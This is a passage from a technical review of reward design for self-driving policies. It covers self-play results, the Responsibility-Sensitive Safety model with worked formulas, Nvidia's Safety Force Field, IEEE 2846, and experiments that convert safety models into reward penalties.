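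Someone still has to choose the weights for the finished car, but they can do so after training and test different values without training a new policy for each. Jaeger and colleagues object that learning so many driving styles may take more data. Their best CaRL policy scored 93.1 on nuPlan after a billion steps, while Gigaflow scored 93.8 after a trillion. But Gigaflow, unlike CaRL, had not trained on nuPlan.

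The reward for driving forward is a form of shaping, and a car could collect it by circling the block. This loophole is small, because circling for six minutes, the length of the longest drive in training, would earn only 0.9 points, less than the reward for a single waypoint.

Long red lights were a bigger problem, because running one can earn more reward than waiting. The designers solved this in the simulator by limiting red lights to 10 seconds during training. In tests, the policy also waited at longer red lights.

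### 17.5 simulated years between incidents

With the cautious weights, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 simulated years, or more than 3 million kilometres, before it hit something or left the road. This is surprising given the reward alone, which subtracts 4 points for a collision at 10 metres per second and adds 1 for each waypoint. If waypoints are 200 metres apart, a car that crashes every 800 metres scores about the same as a parked one.

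As with PDMS, the trained policy did far better than the indifference point, here by a factor of millions. The indifference point matters more when safety and progress conflict.

The test was also much easier than real traffic. The same policy controlled all 50 cars in each simulation, always with the cautious weights, and it drove in the environment where it had trained. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement and added 10 centimetres to each side of the cars' perceived size. They also let the policy make 15 decisions per second instead of about three. The result therefore can't be compared directly with human crash rates.

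### What later self-play experiments add

Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released an open-source reproduction of Gigaflow on 3 December 2026 (*Announcing OpenGigaflow*). Its policy also trained for a trillion steps. In self-play, it drives for about three simulated years, or 680,000 kilometres, between infractions. The researchers caution that this figure comes from familiar maps and traffic made up of copies of the same policy.

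On longest6 v2, OpenGigaflow scored 61 ± 5 and CaRL scored 64 ± 2. PlanT, a network trained to copy PDM-Lite without a reward, scored 62. Unlike OpenGigaflow, CaRL had trained on the kinds of hazard in the test, but OpenGigaflow trained for more than 3,000 times as many steps. These scores don't show a clear advantage for either approach to rewards.

Self-play doesn't explain all of the gains either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a single car with self-play, in which the policy also controlled up to ten other cars, using the same simulator and PPO objective. Average scores across six tests were similar, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates. However, the policy in *TerraZero* (2026), trained only by self-play, scored higher than the best planners designed for nuPlan.

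*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to drive from camera images, using a reward much like Gigaflow's with twelve random settings. The researchers first trained a teacher policy that received exact positions. A second network, which received simple rendered images, then practised driving while learning to copy the teacher's trajectories. Finally, the researchers adapted this network to real camera images.

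In the HUGSIM simulator, the finished policy scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. It did worse in the most aggressive traffic (21.6 against 32.5), where it often gave way and got stuck. But across all the scenes its collisions were slower, averaging 2.0 metres per second against 5.3.

In a further experiment, a simpler version of the network scored 33.2 when it controlled every car during practice and 30.1 when it controlled only one. In both cases the network learned from a teacher trained with this kind of reward, so the difference came from the practice.

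Rowe and colleagues fixed the finished policy's reward weights at what they call a "careful-driver" setting, which has the maximum penalties for collisions and for leaving the road but no penalty for speeding. Training with random weights did not remove the need to check the values they chose.

None of these experiments compared training with different rewards at full scale while keeping everything else the same. The evidence that scale helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular reward.

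### Driving conventions

If a reward scores two behaviors equally, more training can't teach the policy which one to choose. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road with no markings. They can pass safely if both move to their right or both move to their left, and a reward for avoiding collisions and reaching the destination is the same either way. A policy trained in self-play may settle on the side that local drivers don't use, and further self-play will only reinforce that choice.

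Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that their policy, trained without any human data, drove fairly realistically. It scored 0.62 on a Waymo benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, compared with 0.72 for recorded human driving. The policy's score is less impressive than it looks, because a simulation in which every road user stood still scored 0.50.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work well among copies of the policy but are incompatible with people. They kept a minimal reward for reaching the destination safely and added a second training objective that keeps the policy close to human driving. The second objective used 30 minutes of recorded driving, 2,500 times less than comparable imitation-learning methods,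 and training took 15 hours on one consumer GPU.

The resulting policies coordinated well with recorded human drivers who weren't in the training data. But recorded drivers can't react, so this is weaker evidence than a test among real people would be. The designers also have to set another value by hand, which controls how strongly the human data influences the policy.

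## What does a formal safety model define as safe?

The Gigaflow policy drove for about 150,000 simulated hours between incidents. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set a much stricter target of at most one fatal accident in a billion hours, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers in the United States. They calculated that showing a car meets this target would take about 30 billion miles of road driving, and that any change to the planning software would require repeating the test. They also argued that a simulator wouldn't solve the problem, because checking that it represents real traffic accurately is as hard as checking the car.

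Three researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a mathematical model of safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted engineers to be able to prove that a car's decisions meet the model's definition of safety.

RSS doesn't promise that the car will never be in a collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, can do nothing to stop them from hitting it. The car's duty under RSS is narrower. It must never cause a collision, and it must make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes where it can. This follows the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when they might harm others. The researchers turned five informal rules into formulas:

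1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Prevent any accident you can prevent without causing another.

### The safe following distance

Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car, which suddenly brakes hard. The ego needs a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes, but only gently. The gap is safe if the ego still stops without touching the car ahead.

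Four numbers define this worst case. The response time is ρ, and a is the strongest acceleration of the ego during that time. The ego then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, and the leading car brakes at a rate of at most b_max. If v_F is the speed of the ego (the follower) and v_L the speed of the leader, the required gap has three parts:

- **Distance covered during the response time:** v_F·ρ + ½aρ².
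- **The ego's stopping distance:** by now its speed is v_F + aρ. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs v²/2b to stop, so this distance is (v_F + aρ)²/(2b_min).
- **The leader's stopping distance:** v_L²/(2b_max). The leader also moves forward before it stops, which gives the ego more room, so this part is subtracted.

Together they give the minimum safe distance:

d_min = max(0, v_F·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_F + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_L²/(2b_max))

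For example, if both cars drive at 20 metres per second, ρ is 1 second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the three parts are 21, 60.5 and 25 metres, so the ego needs a gap of 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions, but this also rules out a collision before they stop. Once the ego is the faster car, it stays faster until it stops, because it brakes more gently than the leader. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

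Unlike time-to-collision, RSS therefore counts tailgating at matched speed as unsafe.

The result depends heavily on the four numbers. If b_max were infinite, the last part would disappear and the ego would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, so traffic couldn't flow normally. If b_max is too low, a car with good brakes can stop sooner than the formula allows for, and the ego may hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to set these values. They suggested different values for wet or icy roads, and for self-driving cars, which usually respond faster than people. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) gives an average response time of about 0.83 seconds for self-driving cars in Californian trials.

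### Oncoming cars and sideways distance

When two cars drive towards each other, both have to stop within the gap, so their stopping distances add up:

d_min = ½(v₁ + v₁′)ρ + v₁′²/(2b_correct) + ½(|v₂| + v₂′)ρ + v₂′²/(2b_min)

Car 1 is driving in the correct direction for its lane, and car 2 is driving in the wrong direction. By the end of the response time, the cars could reach speeds of v₁′ = v₁ + aρ and v₂′ = |v₂| + aρ. The cars have different braking rates because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect car 2 to brake harder.

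The sideways distance follows the same reasoning. In the worst case, both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until they are no longer drifting. They must still be at least μ apart, a small margin that allows for the slight wobble of any moving car. If car 1 is on the left and speeds to the right are positive, the minimum is

d_side = μ + max(0, ½(v₁ + v₁′)ρ + v₁′²/(2b_s) − [½(v₂ + v₂′)ρ − v₂′²/(2b_s)])

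Here v₁′ = v₁ + a_sρ and v₂′ = v₂ − a_sρ, where a_s and b_s are the limits on sideways acceleration and braking. The first two terms give the distance that car 1 may move to the right. The terms in square brackets give car 2's movement, which is negative if it moves left, so subtracting it increases the required gap.

On a bend, the calculation uses positions along and across the lane, as if the road were straight, so a car that follows the curve has no sideways speed.

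### Danger, proper response and blame

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances between two cars are both unsafe, because cars have to be close in both directions to collide. Cars in neighbouring lanes often drive side by side with no lengthwise gap, and cars in the same lane have no sideways gap, but neither arrangement is dangerous on its own.

The required action, called the proper response, depends on which distance became unsafe last. During the response time, the cars may still accelerate within the assumed limits. After that, they must do the following:

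| Distance that became unsafe last | Proper response |
|---|---|
| Gap to a car ahead | The follower brakes at b_min or harder until the gap is safe. The leader may brake, but no harder than b_max. |
| Gap to an oncoming car | Both cars brake to a full stop. |
| Sideways gap | Both cars stop any sideways movement towards each other. |

Suppose a car in the next lane, just ahead of the ego vehicle, starts to move into the ego's lane. The lengthwise gap was already too short, so the sideways gap is the last to become unsafe. The car cutting in has to stop moving sideways, and the ego, staying in its lane, doesn't have to brake. If the other car had waited until it was far enough ahead, the cut-in would have been safe, and the ego would then have been responsible for keeping the gap.

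If the other car keeps coming anyway, the fifth rule applies. The ego's software assumes that the other car will keep behaving as it is now, and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision and leads out of danger. If one exists, the ego must carry it out, provided that it respects the ego's proper response to everyone else, so the ego may not swerve into a cyclist to avoid a car.

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if they did not respond properly beforehand. When two road users who could see each other collide, at least one of them must have failed to respond properly. The ego can therefore hit someone without being responsible. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who was crossing the road. The car braked hard, but the pedestrian walked into its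 front corner. The car's behaviour was proper under RSS at every time step.

### Right of way and hidden road users

Where two routes cross, one usually has priority. If the car on the other route can still stop before the crossing, the distance is safe and the car with priority may drive on. A green light also gives priority, but the ego vehicle must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough room to do so.

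The same reasoning applies to pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light at a crossing while the ego approaches on green. The ego may assume that the pedestrian will wait and drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the ego still has room to stop, the ego must brake. If it no longer has room and hits the pedestrian, it isn't responsible.

Lin and colleagues consider these rules too rudimentary for uncertain interactions, such as merging onto a motorway. They propose more specific safe distances and responses for merging, which the 2017 definitions cover only in general terms.

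RSS also makes assumptions about road users the ego cannot see. A building at a junction could hide a car travelling at any speed, and a driver who allowed for every possibility would never pull out. RSS therefore limits the speeds the ego must allow for, based on the location and on who has priority. The ego must approach slowly enough to be safe if a car travelling within those limits appears.

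The ego may also assume that a child behind a parked car won't suddenly run into the road, so it can pass without slowing to a crawl. On its website, Mobileye defends this kind of assumption with the example of a residential street lined with parked cars. The safest car would drive extremely slowly there in case a child on an electric bike shot out, but it would block traffic, and no human drives that way. Mobileye concludes that society has to decide how much risk is reasonable.

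### Why no collision occurs if everyone complies

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that cars don't collide if they all respond properly. For any two cars, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before either car starts to move, they can't collide. A stationary car may not set off in a dangerous situation, so when the first one starts, the situation isn't dangerous.
2. The cars can't collide while at least one of the two distances is safe. Before any collision, there must be a moment when the situation becomes dangerous.
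3. Just before that moment, one distance was still safe. By definition, a safe distance leaves enough room for the proper response, even in the worst case. If both cars respond properly, they therefore return to a safe distance or stop approaching each other before they touch.
4. When they next approach each other or set off, they again start from a situation that isn't dangerous, and the argument repeats.

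The argument also works in traffic with many cars. Each neighbouring car sets an upper limit on the ego's acceleration, and the ego satisfies all of them by obeying the strictest. RSS doesn't require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because that requirement could conflict with having to brake for a car in front.

A second proof covers road users who can't see each other. If a third car blocks the view between two others, it must respond properly to both. The two hidden cars can rely on this, and the researchers show that they will behave as if they could see each other.

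The proof makes two promises. If everyone complies, nobody collides. If only the ego complies, it still never hits the car ahead, provided that the leader doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. Both promises depend on assumptions that can fail on a real road:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The leader brakes no harder than b_max | The leader hits a wall and stops faster than its brakes could stop it. |
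| The ego responds within ρ and can brake at b_min | The software is slow, or the road is icy. |
| The ego detects everyone correctly | It misses a car, or brakes hard for one that isn't there. |
| The hardware and software work | A tyre bursts, or a program has a bug. |
| Other road users respond properly | Another driver keeps cutting in. |
| Hidden road users stay within the assumed limits | A child runs out from behind a van. |

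A collision can also have no clear culprit. Suppose the ego follows another car at a safe distance, and that car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The ego can't swerve because another car is beside it, so it hits the stationary vehicle. The ego was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. The car ahead responded improperly, but it wasn't in the collision.

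The proof covers the car's decisions and assumes its sensing is correct. To make sensing reliable, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest three separate systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system has a probability of at most p of making either kind of serious mistake (missing a danger or detecting one that isn't there), the majority is wrong with a probability of at most 6cp². Here c measures how much the systems tend to fail together, and is 1 if their errors are independent. If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, this bound is below one in a billion. Engineers could then test each system on roughly 100,000 hours of driving instead of a billion.

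This saving depends on the systems not failing together. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The researchers expect the errors to differ even in fog, with cameras missing objects and lidar detecting objects that don't exist.

### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes Nvidia's model, which uses a single principle instead of separate rules for following, meeting and cutting in. Every road user has a **safety procedure**, which for a car usually means braking firmly to a stop while staying in its lane.

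A car's **claimed set** contains the places it could occupy at each future moment if it braked at least as hard as its safety procedure requires, up to the physical limit of its brakes. On a map with time as a third dimension, this set forms a solid shape that stretches further ahead the faster the car moves. Before two cars' claimed sets overlap, and for as long as they do, each car must follow its safety procedure or do something that reduces the overlap at least as well.

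When one car follows another, this principle gives them the same duties as RSS does. Braking by the leader wouldn't reduce the overlap, so the leader may drive on, while the follower has to brake. The argument that the cars won't collide is also similar to the one in RSS. A claimed set doesn't grow while the car carries out its safety procedure, so if all cars start braking before their sets meet, the sets never overlap and the cars therefore never touch.

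In Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality*, the company accused Nvidia of repeatedly copying its ideas, most recently RSS. The two models do differ in several ways:

- **Steering and braking:** RSS checks the lengthwise and sideways distances separately, and at least one has to be safe. The Safety Force Field considers both directions together. According to Nistér and colleagues, this lets a car edge diagonally into a slow, crowded lane, where neither distance would be safe by itself.
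- **Right of way:** In RSS, priority helps to determine who has to brake. Nvidia handles it in a separate layer of software, so a mistake about a traffic light can't switch off collision avoidance.
- **Reaction time:** RSS includes it in the formula. The Safety Force Field specifies when a car must begin to brake, so a slower system has to send the command earlier. For use in real cars, Nvidia adds margins for such delays.

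**Reachability analysis** calculates every state that a system could reach under given limits. Claimed sets apply a similar idea, as does RSS where there are no lanes, such as in a car park. RSS calculates the paths each car could take if it braked and if it drove on. The distance between two cars is safe if they wouldn't collide when both brake, or if one can avoid a collision by braking while the other drives on. In their survey of RSS research, Lin and colleagues mention a reachability method for verifying cars that use RSS, but the method's developers tested it only at low speeds.

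### Standards and Mobileye's products

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE (2022) published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions behind such models. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that any safety model for automated driving has to consider in certain scenarios, but doesn't require developers to use RSS. The assumptions concern "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) defines as technically possible and happening at a credible or measurable rate. Under this definition, a developer has to consider hard braking by the car ahead, but not every manoeuvre that physics allows.

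According to IEEE's working group, the standard leaves out errors in perception and prediction and doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. A car could therefore meet the standard and still hit a pedestrian its cameras had missed.

The group has since added two documents. IEEE 3321, from April 2025, gives practical guidance on applying the assumptions, including how to find suitable values for them. An amendment, which IEEE (2026) dates to May 2026, adds scenarios and types of road user. The group's eight voting members at that time were Aurora, Denso, Fortellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Mobileye was not a voting member, but it could be one of the four non-voting members, which IEEE doesn't name.

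Mobileye still presents RSS as part of its self-driving system. The company says it wants the car's driving decisions never to cause an accident, and it still wants regulators to set the balance between safety and usefulness. Mobileye (2026) reports that in March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended the company's safety management system for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without human help under set conditions. The recommendation covers the whole management system, so it isn't specific evidence for the RSS formulas.

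### What a reward designer still has to add

A parked car satisfies both models. RSS requires a stationary car in a dangerous situation to stay where it is, and the Safety Force Field always allows a car to stand still, even in the middle of a junction. A policy trained only to satisfy either model could therefore do so without ever moving.

Neither model makes the ride comfortable. A car could satisfy the Safety Force Field by driving towards an obstacle and braking firmly at the last possible moment, which Nistér and colleagues acknowledge would be unpleasant. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intended their safety constraints for extreme cases, and gave the driving policy a separate reward for ordinary driving, which can cover speed, comfort, following the route and the position of other cars. Their planner chooses from about 10,000 manoeuvres, such as overtaking a particular car. It turns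 each manoeuvre into a trajectory of around ten seconds and usually scores the trajectory by its average reward per step.

RSS also gives no graded measure of danger. If the safe distance is 56.5 metres, gaps of 56 metres and 6 metres are both unsafe. A designer can calculate the shortfall, but RSS doesn't specify how many points to subtract per metre or how to weigh those points against progress.

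Corso and colleagues turned the yes-or-no verdict into a number by calculating the share of time steps in which the car behaved improperly. They used this share in the reward for a program that searches for collisions, so that it would find more collisions that were the car's fault. But the share measures only how long the car behaved improperly, so braking slightly too gently for one second counts as much as not braking at all for that second.

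The Safety Force Field includes a graded measure of how much two claimed sets overlap, called the safety potential. One version uses the time between the first overlap and when the cars would have stopped. This time correlates strongly with impact speed. Nistér and colleagues require only that the value be positive when the sets overlap and zero otherwise, so a designer who uses it in a reward still has to choose its scale.

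Designers also have to decide how to score a collision that isn't the car's fault. If a reward subtracted points only for improper responses under RSS, the car in Corso and colleagues' simulation would lose no points for hitting the pedestrian.

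## How is a safety model turned into a reward, and what happened when it was tried?

RSS only classifies a gap as safe or unsafe, so designers have to decide how many points to deduct for an unsafe gap. The most detailed attempt, from 2025, cut collisions at simulated junctions by about two-fifths, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RSS.

### From a safe distance to a number of points

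The simplest option is a fixed penalty. In *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, Zhang, Kacem and colleagues trained a policy to cross a junction where drivers give way to traffic from the right. An RSS program checks ten times a second whether the situation is dangerous. If it is and the policy doesn't choose to brake, the program brakes for it and the policy loses 0.1 points. The policy loses 15 points for a collision at the car's top speed of 5 metres per second, the same as for 15 seconds of not choosing to brake when in danger.

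A fixed penalty is the same for a slightly short gap as for a near collision. Ibork, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *PALCAS*, use the relative shortfall instead:

r = min((d − d_min) / d_min, 0)

Here d is the actual gap and d_min is the RSS distance. If the required gap is 56.5 metres, a car loses 0.01 points at a gap of 56 metres and 0.89 points at 6 metres. PALCAS is a system of roadside computers that tell connected cars on a motorway when to change lanes, speed up or slow down. It calculates the lengthwise and sideways shortfalls separately and adds them up. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both unsafe, so a car can lose points in PALCAS for a position that RSS allows.

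The penalty also depends on the values chosen for the RSS formula. Ibork and colleagues assume that the follower responds in 0.2 seconds and that the car ahead can brake no harder than the follower, at 4.5 metres per second squared. Two cars driving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) then need a gap of only 9.5 metres, which the follower covers in a third of a second, so a reward can use the formula correctly and still fail to penalise tailgating. If the car ahead could brake at 8 metres per second squared, the required gap would be 53 metres.

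### Objectives ranked by level

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) built a reward that uses RSS, which they had recommended a year earlier in their review of reward functions. They wanted to prevent the blocked-road error, in which a car drives into an obstacle because waiting loses more points than crashing. They attribute this error to rewards that penalise collisions but ignore the risky actions leading up to them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had made a similar complaint in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*.

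The design borrows the idea of ranked objectives from rulebooks:

| Level | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| End of the drive | Reaching the goal, colliding or leaving the road | 50 |
| L0 | Traffic rules, such as speed limits and red lights | 1 |
| L1 | Progress along the route | 1 |
| L1* | Risk from other road users and obstacles | 1 |
| L2 | Driving near the desired speed and the lane centre | 0.25 |
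| L3 | Comfort | 0.0625 |

The weights of the numbered levels from L1 down follow from their rank:

wᵢ = βⁱ⁻¹, with β = 0.25

The objectives need a common scale. Progress, for example, is the distance the car covers in a step divided by the greatest distance it could have covered. A car travelling at 4 metres per second, with a maximum of 6, earns 0.67 points per step.

Rulebooks often put progress last, but Abouelazm and colleagues put it near the top because their reward is a weighted sum. With too little weight on progress, the policy might learn to stay parked. The ranking also isn't strict in a weighted sum. For example, a loss of 0.5 in driving style subtracts 0.125 points, which outweighs a gain of 0.1 in progress.

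When a drive ends, only the top row of the table counts. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, or 25 if the car is too far from the lane centre. Leaving the road loses 50. A collision loses between 25 and 50, depending on the car's speed v:

r_collision = −50 × (0.5 + 0.5·v/v_max)

Running out of time has no penalty, because the researchers didn't want to discourage waiting. However, the driving-style term still subtracts 0.125 points for every step the car stands still, because its speed is then furthest below the desired 4 metres per second. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless wait would lose only 12.5 points, half the penalty for the gentlest collision. With a factor of 0.999, it would lose 125 points, and crashing would again score higher than waiting unless the drive timed out first. So the design makes the blocked-road error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

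### The risk penalty

The risk term surrounds the ego vehicle with a field that is strongest at the point of contact and fades with distance:

p = [((|dₓ| − cₓ)/rₓ)^Pₓ + ((|d_y| − c_y)/r_y)^P_y + 1]⁻⁴

The centres of the two road users are dₓ apart lengthwise and d_y apart sideways. Subtracting cₓ, half their combined length, from dₓ gives the gap between bumpers. Subtracting c_y, half their combined width, from d_y gives the gap between their sides. The desired clearances rₓ and r_y set the length and width of the ellipse. The exponents Pₓ and P_y are 2 or 4, depending on whether the cars are driving the same way, driving towards each other or crossing paths.

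The formula adds the two distances inside the brackets, so a large clearance in either direction reduces the penalty to almost zero. This matches the RSS definition of danger.

Abouelazm and colleagues calculate the penalty twice and give each result a weight of 0.5. One version uses fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. The other takes its clearances from RSS-style stopping distances, so the ellipse grows with speed. They also extend the sideways rules to cover a car that is moving away from another car more slowly than that car could approach. If several road users are nearby, only the most dangerous one counts.

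Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car in the same lane, both at 4 metres per second. The paper assumes a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of up to 6 metres per second squared during that time, and braking at 4 for the ego and 8 for the car ahead. The desired gap is

rₓ = (4 × 0.3 + ½ × 6 × 0.3²) + (4 + 0.3 × 6)²/(2 × 4) − 4²/(2 × 8) = 1.47 + 4.21 − 1 ≈ 4.7 metres

At exactly this gap, the penalty is (1 + 1)⁻⁴ = 1/16, counting only the lengthwise distance. The desired gap would be 5.7 metres for a stationary obstacle ahead and just over 11 metres for an oncoming car at the same speed.

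The fixed penalty, the shortfall and the ellipse respond differently as the gap shrinks. These are the points each subtracts before weighting:

| Gap as a share of the RSS distance | Fixed (if not braking) | Relative shortfall | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The ellipse's penalty starts slightly before the gap becomes unsafe and rises most steeply between the full RSS distance and half of it. The penalty is nearly flat at closer range, where the version with fixed clearances provides most of the warning.

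The penalty is mild compared with the reward for progress. At half the desired gap, the two versions of the penalty together subtract 0.40 points per step, while progress adds 0.67. The penalty outweighs progress only when the gap is below about 1.5 metres. When the car follows at a steady speed, the penalty still favours keeping a distance, because the car would make the same progress from further back. The balance between penalty and progress matters more when keeping a safe gap means slowing down.

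### Crossing cars

For cars on crossing paths, Abouelazm and colleagues replace the RSS-based half of the penalty with time-to-collision. They draw a circle around each car and calculate when the circles would touch if both cars accelerated towards each other as hard as possible. The penalty is

p = −log₁₀(TTC / 7)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A time-to-collision of 7 seconds or more loses nothing, 3.5 seconds loses 0.30 points, and 0.7 seconds or less loses 1.

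*Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used almost the same formula for following another car. It reports that published thresholds ranged from 1.5 to 5 seconds, and it took its own 7-second limit from recorded traffic, where about a tenth of the values were lower. The 2025 version makes harsher assumptions about acceleration, but a person still chose the threshold. For crossing traffic, this part of the safety-model reward is therefore closer to a case-based reward.

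### The junction experiment

Abouelazm and colleagues tested their reward in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. The policy receives a front camera image, a grid of lidar measurements, the car's own motion, and a command such as "turn left". It chooses a target speed and a sideways offset from the lane centre. A planner generates a trajectory that meets both targets, and a controller follows it. They trained the policy with a deep Q-network (DQN), which predicts the return of each available action and normally picks the one with the highest predicted return.

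Training took place at seven junctions and testing at three others. The researchers placed vehicles and obstacles at random and tested three traffic densities, measured as a share of the maximum number allowed. They trained policies with the same network, settings and number of steps on three versions of the reward. One contained only traffic rules and progress, another added driving style and comfort, and the full version added risk. This table compares the last two:

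| Traffic density | Collisions without / with risk term (%) | Off-road exits without / with (%) | Successful drives without / with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5 / 19.6 | 0.2 / 7.3 | 64.0 / 73.1 |
| 0.75 | 53.9 / 30.5 | 0.1 / 8.9 | 45.5 / 60.6 |
| 1.0 | 62.7 / 38.8 | 0.0 / 12.8 | 36.3 / 48.4 |

According to the abstract, the reward "decreases collision rates by 21% on average". This matches the table, where the collision rate falls by an average of 21 percentage points, or about 42 per cent of its original level.

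Adding the risk term made the car safer without slowing it much. In the lightest traffic, its average speed rose from 3.26 to 3.47 metres per second, and in the densest it fell from 2.91 to 2.78. These speeds are low, so the experiment provides no evidence about faster roads.

The rise in off-road exits offset nearly half of the reduction in collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. But under their reward, leaving the road always loses 50 points, while a collision at 3 metres per second loses 37.5, so a policy forced to choose between the two would score higher by colliding. The running risk penalty may have pushed the car sideways, away from traffic, before it had learned where the road ended, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

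The policy trained only on traffic rules and progress had the lowest success rate at every traffic density, between 21 and 34 per cent. It left the road in 17 to 23 per cent of drives, and adding terms for driving style and comfort almost eliminated these exits. In the densest traffic, those terms had no clear effect on collisions (61.9 per cent without them and 62.7 per cent with them), and only the risk term made a large difference.

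The paper also reports a higher cumulative reward for the full version, but this is weak evidence. If the researchers scored every policy on the full reward, the full version had an advantage because it was the only one trained on that reward. If they scored each policy on its own reward, the totals aren't comparable.

### How much of this is due to RSS?

Both baselines are the same reward with parts removed, so the experiment shows that a continuous risk penalty worked better than none, which many designers would have expected. It doesn't compare the RSS-based penalty with a plain distance or time-to-collision penalty.

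Much of the added term doesn't come from RSS. Half its weight goes to the version with fixed clearances, which could also be used in a case-based reward. The other half uses time-to-collision for crossing traffic, probably the main danger at a junction, and uses RSS-style distances only in the remaining cases, such as following a car, meeting an oncoming one or approaching an obstacle. A more informative experiment would keep the ellipse but replace the stopping distances with fixed ones. The paper also doesn't report how much collision rates vary across repeated training runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because the fall was this large at all three densities.

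The PALCAS experiments don't isolate the effect of the RSS penalty either. Ibork and colleagues simulated a five-lane motorway with slip roads and compared their system against a single central controller and against roadside computers that didn't share what they had learned. These comparisons test how the computers learn, not what the reward contains.

They also removed the part of the reward that encourages cars to change lanes in time for their exit. When the system controlled 60 per cent of the traffic, the share of controlled cars that collided rose from 2.5 to 26.3 per cent. The RSS penalty, which had the largest weight, was still in the reward, so it wasn't enough by itself to keep collisions low. The removed part also uses time-to-collision, with a threshold of 1.5 seconds, to judge whether a lane change is feasible, which could explain some of the increase.

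Yan and colleagues' motorway system, which gives no reward when gaps are unsafe, calculates the safe distance differently from RSS. Its formula assumes that the following car keeps its speed during the reaction time and then brakes as hard as it can, whereas RSS assumes that the car speeds up and then brakes gently. At 20 metres per second, with a one-second reaction time and both cars able to brake at 8 metres per second squared, Yan and colleagues' formula requires a gap of 20 metres, compared with 56.5 metres in the RSS example. Their experiment with and without the reward machine didn't test the formula against a fixed gap.

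No published experiment appears to have compared policies trained with an RSS penalty and with a well-tuned time-to-collision penalty while keeping everything else the same. For now, the main argument for preferring RSS in a reward is that it penalizes situations that time-to-collision misses, such as tailgating at the same speed as the car ahead.

### Scoring the distance from a broken rule

A designer can also write traffic rules in a formal language and reward the car for staying well within them. One such language, signal temporal logic, describes how measurements change over time. In one formula for a simulated motorway, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues require the car's speed to stay at or below 25 metres per second for ten steps.

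The **robustness** of a drive measures by how much it satisfies or violates this formula. For the speed formula, robustness is 25 minus the highest speed in those ten steps. A car that peaks at 22 scores 3, and one that peaks at 28 scores −3. If a rule joins two conditions with "and", its robustness is the lower of their two scores, and if it joins them with "or", its robustness is the higher.

*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) proposed using robustness as a reward for robots and tried it on tasks such as placing toast. It argued that hand-written rewards leave loopholes for a robot to exploit. Robustness gives the policy a graded signal and comes directly from the rule, so the designer doesn't have to invent a penalty for each violation. But the designer still has to choose a scale. If a rule covers both a gap in metres and a speed in metres per second, taking the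 lower score compares quantities in different units. Only the worst moment of the drive counts, so a policy can improve every other moment without changing its reward.

In 2025, *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* applied the method to three German motorway rules, ranked in this order:

1. **Safe distance:** keep enough room to avoid a collision even if vehicles ahead stop suddenly. If another car cuts in, restore the gap within a set time.
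2. **No-overtaking signs:** stay in the rightmost lane where a sign forbids overtaking.
3. **Traffic on the left:** don't drive faster than vehicles in the lanes to the left. The original rule makes exceptions for queues and slow traffic.

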